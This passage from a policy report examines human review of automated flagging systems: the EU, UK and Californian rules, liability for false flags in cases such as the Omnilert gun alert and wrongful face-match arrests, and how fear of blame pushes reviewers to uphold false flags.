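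| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | Starts 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow setup of national supervision. It also replaces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures to support their learning, because the old duty burdened small firms in particular. Until December 2027, this weaker duty is the only one in the AI Act that covers training for most reviewers.

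### British and Californian definitions

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rule, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data. Ministers can make further regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

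British institutions also need a reviewer less often than European ones. They may automate most significant decisions without relying on consent, a contract or a special law, provided they tell the person and offer human review on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

California defines human involvement more concretely, in rules its privacy agency finalised in September 2025. Businesses that use software in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care must comply by 1 January 2027. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result.

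The second condition is the most demanding, but it is unclear which records count as "relevant". HMRC's temporary staff could have studied the whole file without seeing the payroll records. That would meet the condition if "relevant" covers only what is already in the file, but not if it also covers records the institution could easily have looked up. Reviewers would let far more false flags stand under the first reading.

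### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Green thinks the whole approach is mistaken because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require. Green also thinks that, because the policies are written as if people can, a promise of human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable.

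An agency can then answer complaints about an error-prone system by pointing to the staff who check it. When a wrong decision gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame those staff. Green calls the result "a false sense of security".

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could start using it only after this report had gone through public review and been approved. Some algorithms would not be approved however many people checked them, because they violate rights or do not suit the decision.

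HMRC's experience suggests that this evidence would have to be specific. In the agency's pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records before any payment stopped. HMRC then launched the scheme with temporary staff, who at first did not do this search. A report based on the pilot could have won approval for a procedure that HMRC did not later use. Under Green's system, a change in staff or in the order of checks should require new evidence.

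### Defining what the person is for

Green's reading of the research is too pessimistic as a general rule. Experiments with faces and essays support it, but their reviewers had little to examine beyond the flagged material. Green had government algorithms in mind, not breast screening, but breast screening shows that reviewers with new evidence can remove most false flags. This strengthens the case for testing each arrangement rather than giving up on reviewers.

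The Uber litigation partly counters the charge that these rules let institutions escape responsibility. Uber had pointed to its reviewers, but the appeal court still held the company responsible. Green's objection still holds in one respect, because Uber could meet the court's test by interviewing every flagged driver and might still dismiss many honest ones.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree that lawmakers often add people to automated systems carelessly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they notice that software does something badly and assume that adding a person will fix it. But people and machines create new problems when they work together, so Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the whole arrangement, including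 how the software presents its results and how the institution organises the work. They draw on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

They also want lawmakers to say what the person is there to do, and they distinguish nine possible roles. Besides correcting errors, the person may be there to give reasons for a decision, respect the dignity of whoever it affects, take responsibility for it, or slow the process down.

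These roles need different resources. A teacher who hears a flagged student out and explains the decision has treated the student with respect, even if she can't tell whether a machine wrote the essay. A reviewer whose job is to catch wrong flags needs evidence, such as earlier drafts, and time to study it. Unlike Green, Crootof and colleagues allow that a reviewer who catches few errors can still be worth having, if the reviewer serves some other stated purpose. The risk is that an institution offers students a courteous conversation and then tells the public that it has a safeguard against mistakes, which is the false reassurance Green warns about. A law that names error correction as the purpose would at least make it natural to ask how many errors the reviewers correct.

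### Error rates after review

None of these rules requires an institution to measure how many of its decisions are still wrong after a person has checked them. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a law authorising automated decisions must oblige institutions to take measures that minimise the risk of errors, but it did not specify an error rate. The figures missing from Uber's defence were about conversations with drivers, not mistakes. The AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their software is, but that describes the flags before anyone has reviewed them. The British and Californian definitions concern the reviewer's part in a decision, not whether the decision was right.

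Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition comes closer. Green quotes its requirement of "meaningful human review" for high-impact decisions. The law also makes agencies report the software's rate of false matches and say how they will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. That threshold is the same whatever the base rate. The invented system has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, so its operator would not have to say how it will deal with the errors, even though 9,999 of the system's 10,089 flags are false. Again, the figure measures the software's errors, not the errors that remain after human review.

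Lawmakers have a fair reason not to set one maximum error rate for everything, since the right trade-off between false flags and missed cases varies with the use. They could still require each institution to measure and publish its own error rate. In the invented example, a single reviewer upholds 1,081 flags. If independent investigators reopened 200 of them at random, they would find about 15 true ones, which would show that precision was probably between 5% and 12%. At five hours a case, the check would take 1,000 hours, a little over seven months of one person's work. Michigan's review of its fraud findings produced a figure of this kind, but only years after the decisions.

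## Who is liable for a false flag that a person approved?

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun-detection system flagged a crisp packet as a gun. School safety staff had already cancelled the alert, but the principal forwarded the image to an officer. In November 2026, four students sued the school district, the police and Omnilert, which makes the system.

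American law has no single rule for false flags, so a court would judge the staff, their employer and the vendor separately. Staff are liable for their own conduct unless an immunity protects them. Their employer's liability depends on which law the claimant sues under. Vendors are usually the hardest to sue, because they rarely deal with the person flagged or make the final decision. Someone can therefore prove that a flag was false and still get no compensation.

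### The alert that staff had cancelled

An independent investigation found that the alert had been cancelled before anyone called the police, according to International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026). Most other details come from the students' complaint, which no court has tested.

Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, describes the plaintiffs' allegations. Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, missed the mistake and passed the alert on. Within two minutes, two school safety officials and a police sergeant decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert, and the system sent a second text message to report this. More than ten minutes later, the principal opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the officer stationed at the school, who forwarded it to police.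 Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, gave a similar account of the school's part eight days after the incident.

If the complaint is right, each defendant made a different mistake. Omnilert produced the false flag and failed to catch it. The district had no reliable way to make a cancellation final. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that officials used the system "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts." The principal passed on an alert that colleagues had already cancelled. The officers drew their guns although one of their sergeants had helped cancel it.

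Omnilert could argue that its error did no harm until somebody ignored the correction. The students can reply that the company should have expected such mistakes. They cite a finding by Maryland's education inspector general that more than 99% of the system's alerts in the county's schools were false and needed no police response. The invented system has about the same precision. The students contrast the finding with marketing that promised the software could tell guns from phones and hand tools.

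After the incident, Omnilert said the process "had functioned as intended", according to the complaint. It has since said it is "truly sorry" for the students' fear and is reviewing the lawsuit.

### When staff are personally liable

The students rely partly on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Officials can often end such a case early by claiming qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless earlier law had made the rule they broke clear to any reasonable official. Courts often look for an earlier decision with similar facts, so the defence is especially useful when the technology is new.

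A federal judge in Kentucky rejected that defence in November 2026 in a case about facial recognition. Alain Vizcay Osorio had gone to jail on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, alleging that Kilmer had relied on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Judge S. Chad Meredith's ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

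Police have long needed probable cause for an arrest, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime. Meredith treated an unsupported match as falling short of that standard, so Osorio did not need an earlier case about the same kind of software, even though the technology was new.

Meredith also dealt with the arrest warrant, which usually gives an officer strong protection because a judge has approved the arrest. But that judge is in effect another reviewer of the same file, which in this case the detective wrote. An official who leaves out a flag's weaknesses can't rely on the judge's approval. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

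The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Kilmer did anything wrong, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge's decision.

Even officers who lose immunity rarely pay the damages themselves. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, found in 2014 that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against American police. Immunity therefore mainly determines whether the person wrongly arrested receives any money from a civil rights claim.

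### Policies that call a match only a lead

According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police department's policy lets officers use a face match as a lead but not to establish identity. Many police forces have similar rules. These rules are sensible, and they also affect who is liable. If an officer arrests someone on a match alone, the city can say he broke its policy, and the vendor can say he misused its product.

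A 2026 lawsuit in Florida challenges that defence. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that a face search on grainy footage had put him on a list of possible matches. It quotes the city's policy, under which search results are "strictly investigative leads". The complaint objects that the policy gave officers no concrete steps for confirming a lead and did not tell them how to assess image quality, what other evidence to find, or what to disclose to the judge.

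According to the complaint, the officer already had evidence that pointed away from Dillon. Number-plate records showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area around the date of the crime, and the suspect was supposedly a regular customer of a restaurant in a city Dillon had never visited. The officer allegedly left this evidence out of his warrant application. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation. If this is true, the written rule that a match is only a lead did not affect how he used this one.

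The complaint also explains why a photo lineup, a common way to confirm a match, may confirm nothing. Police show a witness the flagged person's photograph among photographs of other people. The software picked the flagged person because he resembles the culprit, while the police picked the others because they resemble him. An innocent look-alike will therefore usually resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup does, and a witness who chooses him repeats the software's error. According to the complaint, there are 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, and in more than half of them a witness chose the wrong person in this way.

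If courts count a witness's choice from a photo line-up as corroboration, police can satisfy a rule against "uncorroborated" matches without any independent evidence. Detroit and Indiana prevent this by prohibiting arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up, according to the complaint.

### When an employer has to pay for its staff

Under negligence law, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its staff carelessly cause while doing their jobs. The claimant doesn't have to show that the employer itself did anything wrong. If a supermarket worker negligently ejects the wrong customer after a face match, the customer can generally claim against the supermarket.

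In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), however, the US Supreme Court held that a city is not liable under Section 1983 merely because it employs the official who broke the law. The claimant has to show that a policy or custom of the city caused the violation. Failing to train staff can count as such a policy, but only if the failure amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights, which requires more than carelessness.

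Lawyers therefore try to show a pattern, because a city that might not be liable for one officer's mistake could be liable for inadequate training across the force. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a case that began when a casino's software flagged Jason Killinger as a possible match. The suit alleges that police in Reno, Nevada, have made thousands of unlawful arrests after face matches because nobody trained them properly. In the Dillon case, lawyers could use the policy's lack of concrete steps for the same purpose.

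The Dillon suit also names the people who supplied and ran the face search. The Pinellas County sheriff operates the database, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022, and the Jacksonville sheriff's office searched it for the smaller city force. According to the complaint, the operator's training materials leave the final decision about a match to the user without explaining how to make it. Dillon did not sue the software company. A public body can therefore supply a search tool as a vendor would, and pass the duty of checking matches to its users.

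When a claim involves several public bodies, one may settle while the others continue to contest it. In a Minnesota case over facial recognition, Hennepin County paid $10,000 to the claimant, Perryman, according to the ACLU of Minnesota. The lawsuit had asked for more than $250,000 and was still pending against the city of Bloomington in August 2024.

### What Michigan paid

Claimants cannot use Section 1983 to get damages from a state itself. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, people whom Michigan's unemployment agency had wrongly accused of fraud instead sued in state court under the state's constitution, arguing that the agency had taken their money without fair notice or a hearing. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled four to three in 2022 that they could seek damages.

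The state then settled for $20 million, and a court approved the deal in January 2024. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of claimants at about 3,000, out of roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused. The settlement averages about $6,700 per claimant before legal fees. The state had already returned the money it took from people, so the settlement was for the harm that followed. Some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and many had used the earlier refunds to pay their lawyers.

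The claimants waited nearly nine years. The settlement shows that an agency can end up paying for decisions it left to software, though it is not a ruling that the state was at fault. It also shows that the threat of a lawsuit can be weak. More than nine in ten of the people wrongly accused received none of the $20 million, so the payment was much smaller than the total harm.

### Claims against Michigan's contractors

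Michigan had hired private companies to build its system, and some of the accused sued those companies as well. Normally only the government can violate someone's constitutional rights, but in 2018 a federal court in Michigan let claims against the contractors proceed in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. The court reasoned that companies so closely involved in a state's fraud decisions could plausibly count as acting for the state. Like the Kentucky ruling, this one did not decide whether the defendants were liable.

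The reasoning fits software that makes findings by itself better than software that only advises. A company whose program accuses somebody and imposes the penalty is doing the agency's job. If an official reads the flag and then decides, the company can argue that the government acted and that it only supplied information. Adding a reviewer may therefore protect the company from this kind of claim, even if the reviewer changes very few decisions.

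People can also sue a vendor for negligence, but they commonly face two obstacles. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as a stopped benefit, to people who had no contract with the defendant. The vendor may also argue that the reviewer's mistake, not the software's, caused the harm.

That second argument should often fail, because a later mistake by somebody else does not usually release the first party if the mistake was foreseeable. Experiments have repeatedly found that people accept wrong suggestions from software, so a vendor can foresee that a reviewer might uphold a false flag. Omnilert's version of the argument is stronger than most vendors' because other people had caught its mistake and said so before the principal acted.

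### A flag for terrorism based on a name

The American credit agency TransUnion sold a service that compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If the first and last names were the same or similar, the service put an alert on the person's credit report. It did not compare dates of birth, although TransUnion had them. In 2011, a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after seeing such an alert, so his wife bought it.

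Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. American law requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully failed to do so and awarded more than $60 million, which an appeal court cut to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of these people could not sue over the false alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period the case covered. The other 6,332 had a false alert in their files, but nobody had shown that a business had seen it. The majority held that this second group had suffered no concrete harm, which federal courts require before hearing a claim.

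The ruling is partly sensible for human review. If a reviewer clears a false flag before anyone acts on it, the person flagged may never have been harmed, so prompt checking can protect both that person and the vendor. But the ruling also weakens the incentive to build accurate software. A vendor could produce thousands of false flags and be sued in federal court only over those that somebody passed on. Whoever employs the reviewers pays to clear the rest.

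TransUnion also pointed out that its alerts described people only as "potential" matches. The majority did not accept that this wording removed the harm, because a business that sees someone labelled a potential terrorist may treat them much like a terrorist. The same reasoning counts against police forces and vendors who think that calling a flag a lead is enough. Its legal reach is limited, though, because the claim rested on a law about credit reports, and no comparable law requires accuracy from many other flagging systems, including cameras that look for guns.

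### What a disclaimer changes

Software vendors commonly state in their contracts that they do not promise accurate results. They may also limit their liability to what the customer has paid over some period, such as a year, and require the customer to check the output. Turnitin, for example, warns teachers that its AI-detection score should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

A student has not signed the university's contract with the vendor, so its terms do not normally take away her right to sue. They mainly determine how the vendor and the institution split the cost. Suppose a council pays a vendor £50,000 a year, and a court orders it to pay £400,000 to people it falsely accused. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the council can recover at most £50,000 from the vendor, even if the software caused every mistake.

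Some contracts also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. If the council had indemnified the vendor, the council would ultimately pay claimants who won against the vendor. An indemnity from the vendor would make the vendor cover successful claims against the council, provided it had enough money. The law often limits the indemnities public bodies can give, but a small council buying a standard product may have little power to negotiate the rest of the contract.

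A warning can still help the vendor in court, because it is evidence that the vendor told users about the risk. How much it should help depends on whether users can follow it. A detective can usually follow a warning to check a suspect's whereabouts before an arrest. But a teacher who has only the essay cannot verify a detector's score, so a warning to verify it shifts responsibility to her for a check she cannot do.

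### Europe's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for certain harms caused by defective products. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A claimant has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, that she suffered one of the listed harms, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove carelessness. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will still cover older systems.

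Two provisions matter especially when a person has approved the flag. Under the first, the manufacturer owes the injured person no less when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm, so a hospital software company could not pay less by blaming the radiologist. Under the second, the manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes the injured person.

But the directive covers few of the harms that false flags usually cause.

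| Harm from a false flag | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Injury from an unnecessary medical procedure | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological illness after a false accusation | Yes |
| Distress that is not a medically recognised condition | Not by itself |
| A benefit wrongly stopped | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A false accusation or damaged reputation | Not by itself |
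| A breach of privacy, or discrimination | Not by itself |

Under the directive, someone who becomes clinically depressed because of a false accusation of fraud may be able to claim for the illness and for earnings lost through it. Someone who loses a benefit because of a false accusation but stays well cannot claim under the directive. The person who became ill would still have to show that the software was defective, and a single false flag may not prove that, because any useful system makes some mistakes. The error rate, the vendor's statements about it and the design of the warnings would all matter.

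Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes proving it excessively difficult. These rules help people who have no access to the software or its records.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harms that the product rules don't cover. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the software's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

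The proposal might have done little for people harmed by flags that a reviewer approved. According to its preamble, it did not need to cover cases where software only gave advice and a person then made the decision, since the harm could be traced to that person in the ordinary way. It is possible to trace who signed the decision, but the preamble does not account for how hard it can be to learn what the software showed the reviewer and whether she would have decided the same way without it.

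People in the EU can also seek compensation under the GDPR, which covers financial loss and distress. They have to show that an organisation broke data protection law, for instance by letting software alone make a significant decision without a legal basis, and that this harmed them. Someone whose benefit was wrongly stopped could therefore get compensation under the GDPR when the product rules offer none. If the organisation followed the data rules but made a mistake, the claimant would need another ground, such as national law on negligence or defamation.

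### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

These rules developed separately, and none of them starts from the question of how to prevent false flags. Economists and some lawyers use a test that starts from prevention. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in the 1970s that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then pay for a precaution only when it costs less than the harm it prevents.

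In the invented example, one reviewer upholds flags against about 1,000 innocent people. The table compares three ways to reduce that number. Each row starts from the original system, so the effects can't be added together.

| Precaution | Who controls it | Staff time | Innocent people spared | Guilty people no longer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold one step | Whoever sets the threshold | Saves about 2,250 hours | 900 | 9 |
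| Correct the 500 misleading files | Whoever keeps the records | Depends on the fault | 500 | 0 |
| Check upheld flags against outside evidence | The institution | 270 hours | 900 | 8 |

The threshold is the easiest to change, because raising it also saves work, but the institution then no longer finds the nine guilty people. The liability test points to the vendor if the vendor fixes the threshold or recommends one based on misleading tests, and to the institution if it chooses a low threshold against good advice.

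Often neither the vendor nor the institution can choose well alone, because the vendor can better measure the software's error rates and the institution can better estimate the base rate. If either keeps its figure secret or never works it out, the other can't know how many flags will be false.

Whoever can correct bad data, or knows that it is unsuitable, should usually be responsible for it. Michigan's agency could have asked employers for weekly wages before using quarterly averages to accuse people. The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data could not establish where somebody lived, so HMRC could then have prevented the errors more easily than the Home Office. If a supplier knows that its records contain errors and doesn't say so, its customers can't be expected to find every one.

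The institution almost always controls the check. It decides how long reviewers have, which records they can open, and whether anything happens to the person before the review ends. In the example, the outside check takes 18 minutes of staff time for each innocent person it spares, which costs £9 at a hypothetical £30 an hour. Unless the eight missed cases are very serious, preventing even modest harm to each innocent person would justify the check.

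The individual reviewer is rarely the person best placed to prevent a mistake. She can't change the threshold, and extra care won't reveal the mistake in a misleading file. But sometimes she already has evidence that the flag is false. According to the complaints, the Maryland principal needed only to read a cancellation message, and the Florida officer had number-plate records that pointed away from his suspect. It is fair to hold staff responsible for ignoring evidence they had, but not for lacking evidence their employer never gave them.

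### The case for shared liability

Calabresi's test works best when one party can prevent most of the harm. With false flags, the vendor can improve the software and the institution can improve its review, and each improvement may be worthwhile even after the other has been made. The vendor would have little reason to fix the software's errors if only the institution had to pay, and institutions would be encouraged to save money on reviewers if only the vendor did.

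A fixed split of damages doesn't solve this. Suppose false flags will cause £100,000 of harm, and the vendor could prevent £30,000 of it by spending £20,000 on better software. The improvement is worth making, but if the vendor always pays half the damages, it saves only £15,000, so it won't spend the £20,000. The same applies to the institution's spending on its reviewers.

A better rule bases each party's share of liability on what it failed to do. If the vendor must pay for the whole £30,000 of harm that a reasonable improvement would have prevented, it will make the improvement. An institution that skips a worthwhile check should likewise pay for all the harm the check would have prevented. Courts would sometimes find these amounts hard to estimate, particularly when both failures contributed to the same false accusation.

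That difficulty should not delay compensation for the person accused. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full amount from any legally responsible party, and the parties then settle their shares among themselves. The GDPR uses a similar rule when more than one organisation is responsible for the same damage. But a defendant who played a small part in the mistake may have to pay everything if the others have no money.

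The institution should usually pay first, because it chose the system and acted on the flag, and the person harmed knows who it is. It should then be able to recover money from a vendor that sold defective software or misstated its error rates, so contracts should not cap the vendor's liability for such failures at a year's fees. Staff should seldom be personally liable unless they ignored clear evidence or deliberately misled somebody.

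Under this approach, both the district and Omnilert would face questions in the Baltimore County case. The district could have told principals never to forward a cancelled alert. Omnilert could perhaps have stamped "cancelled" across the image, or locked it, so that nobody could mistake it for a live warning. That change to the software could protect students at every school that uses it. Besides damages, the students are seeking a similar safeguard, a court order that would stop the county from using the system until it adopts proper procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations.

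## How does the fear of blame change what reviewers decide?

Reviewers seldom pay damages for a wrong decision, but they can lose a promotion or a job over one, and the two possible mistakes rarely have the same consequences for them. A caseworker who clears a real fraudster may have to explain why she did so when the fraud is discovered. One who upholds a false flag can say that the software had flagged the case. So a reviewer who is good at telling true flags from false ones may still uphold flags she believes are false.

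### The reviewer's threshold

Suppose a reviewer has studied a flag and puts the chance that it is true at p. If she upholds it, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × U, where U is what upholding a false flag costs her. If she clears it, her expected cost is p × C, where C is what clearing a true flag costs her. Upholding is the cheaper choice when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × U, which rearranges to:

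uphold when p > U ÷ (U + C)

If clearing a true flag and upholding a false one are equally bad for the reviewer, she upholds flags that are more likely true than false. If clearing a true flag is 49 times as bad for her, the threshold is 1 ÷ 50, so she upholds any flag with more than a 2% chance of being true.

The blame a reviewer can expect for clearing a fraud or accusing an innocent person depends on the chance that somebody discovers the mistake. If cleared frauds never resurface and wrongly accused people complain loudly, a reviewer who fears blame will clear too many flags.

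The table applies the rule to the 10,089 flags in the invented example. Every row describes the same reviewer, with the same ability to tell true flags from false ones, but the rows differ in how bad each kind of mistake would be for her. The results come from the usual statistical model of such judgements.

| Cost to her of a missed case, if a false accusation costs 1 | She upholds flags with a chance above | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Precision |
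|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26 | 9 | 74% |
| 9 | 10% | 56 | 118 | 32% |
| 49 | 2% | 75 | 547 | 12% |
| 111 | 0.9% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 89 | about 3,360 | 2.6% |

The fourth row describes the reviewer from the earlier sections, who upholds 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones. Her behaviour makes sense only if a missed case is about 111 times as bad for her as a false accusation.

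Suppose the public thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false accusation, but the reviewer treats it as 49 times as bad. She finds 19 more guilty people than she would using the public's ratio, but she also accuses 429 more innocent people, which the public would consider too many for that gain. The extra accusations come from her incentives, since she could have avoided them with the same files and the same ability to judge them.

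Fear of blame undermines review even more when the software is good. At the highest threshold in the example, the system produces 40 true flags and ten false ones. A reviewer who wanted only to minimise mistakes would uphold about 39 of the true flags and two of the false ones. If she instead weighs wrongly dismissing a flag 49 times as heavily as wrongly upholding one, she upholds all 40 true flags and about eight of the false ones, because most flags that look false to her still have more than a 2% chance of being true.

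### Blame for clearing a true flag

Nobody has measured the ratio for working reviewers, but several experiments have measured how harshly other people judge them. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University had 1,334 American adults act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. About half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the rest about one who missed a cancer. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about an AI system that had examined the same images. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

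| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct flag made the radiologist look worse in both cases. In the bleed case, telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false removed this effect entirely. That is reasonable, because overriding a system that is wrong half the time is less careless than overriding one that is nearly always right. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the figure by under six points, a difference that could easily be chance with about 130 people in each group. Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is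 that people tend to think AI "is magic" until they hear about its errors.

A follow-up from March 2026 used the brain bleed again, with 282 new jurors. The AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. When she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 75% of jurors found that she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% when she had looked once before seeing the flag and again afterwards. Baird describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that patients then face unnecessary tests and worry.

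*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that the follow-up cannot separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of forming an opinion first. Either way, the procedure protected a radiologist who gave the same wrong answer both times. In the earlier experiments, judging first did little to stop people from following bad advice, so the procedure may help the reviewer's defence more than her accuracy. It also takes longer, and in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein leaves each practice to weigh that trade-off.

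People judging a court case showed much less of this pattern. In an experiment with more than 2,700 Americans, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, described a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. Compared with a judge who had decided without advice, participants blamed the judge about 6% more if an algorithm had recommended prison and about 9% more if it had recommended probation, so following the algorithm did not reduce the blame. Some participants apparently thought that a judge who agreed with an algorithm had let it make the judge's decision. Neither difference appeared in a further sample.

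### Blame for upholding a false one

All three studies are about someone who cleared a true flag. The threshold depends just as much on what happens to a reviewer who upholds a false flag, and the closest evidence on that is about chemotherapy.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was. The doctor was treating a cancer patient and had received AI advice to give either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or chose the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version. The doctor had therefore either followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

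Doctors were judged more favorably for following the software's wrong advice than for rejecting its correct advice. Those who followed wrong advice scored 5.8 when it was the standard dose and 5.1 when it was the unusual one. Those who rejected correct advice scored 3.9 and 4.6, respectively.

That advantage has either shrunk since then or was always smaller than the original experiment found. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023. Among Americans, the gap between following and rejecting standard advice was 0.7 points, compared with 1.9 in the original. There was no significant gap for unusual advice. German doctors, whose opinions carry great weight in their country's malpractice cases, also preferred colleagues who followed standard advice, rating them 6.0, compared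 with 5.3 for those who rejected it.

How jurors judge a wrong dose is a poor guide to how they would judge a false accusation. The doctor was trying to help the patient, whereas a fraud investigator who upholds a false flag harms somebody the agency suspects. Jurors might judge the investigator more harshly, and the Kentucky detective's case shows that investigators can be sued over a wrongful arrest. Until somebody runs the experiment with a benefit claim or a face match, the idea that reviewers have more to fear from clearing a flag than from upholding it is plausible for medicine but largely a guess elsewhere.

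### What judges did when the blame changed

Evidence about real decisions comes from Kentucky courts, where judges setting bail could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not demand money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate.

Judges' decisions changed even though the method of prediction stayed the same. Albright (2025) estimates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The estimate accounts for some judges having ignored the predictions before the policy required them to look. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, although judges could have learned little about them from the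 score that they didn't already know.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if the defendant later offends. This lowers C in the formula and raises the threshold. The judges may also have obeyed what they took to be an instruction, and the court records can't show what they were afraid of.

Judges have more to lose from a visible mistake when an election is near. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed court dates and new offences hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public.

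### Fines that make reports worthless

An institution can respond to blame in the same way as a single reviewer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that must tell the government about suspected money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which tells it whether laundering is more or less likely but never makes it certain. Filing a report costs it a little more. The government sees whether the bank filed a report but not how suspicious the bank was. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines it for reporting an innocent customer.

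A bank that has monitored a transaction therefore reports it when:

chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it without a report × fine > cost of filing

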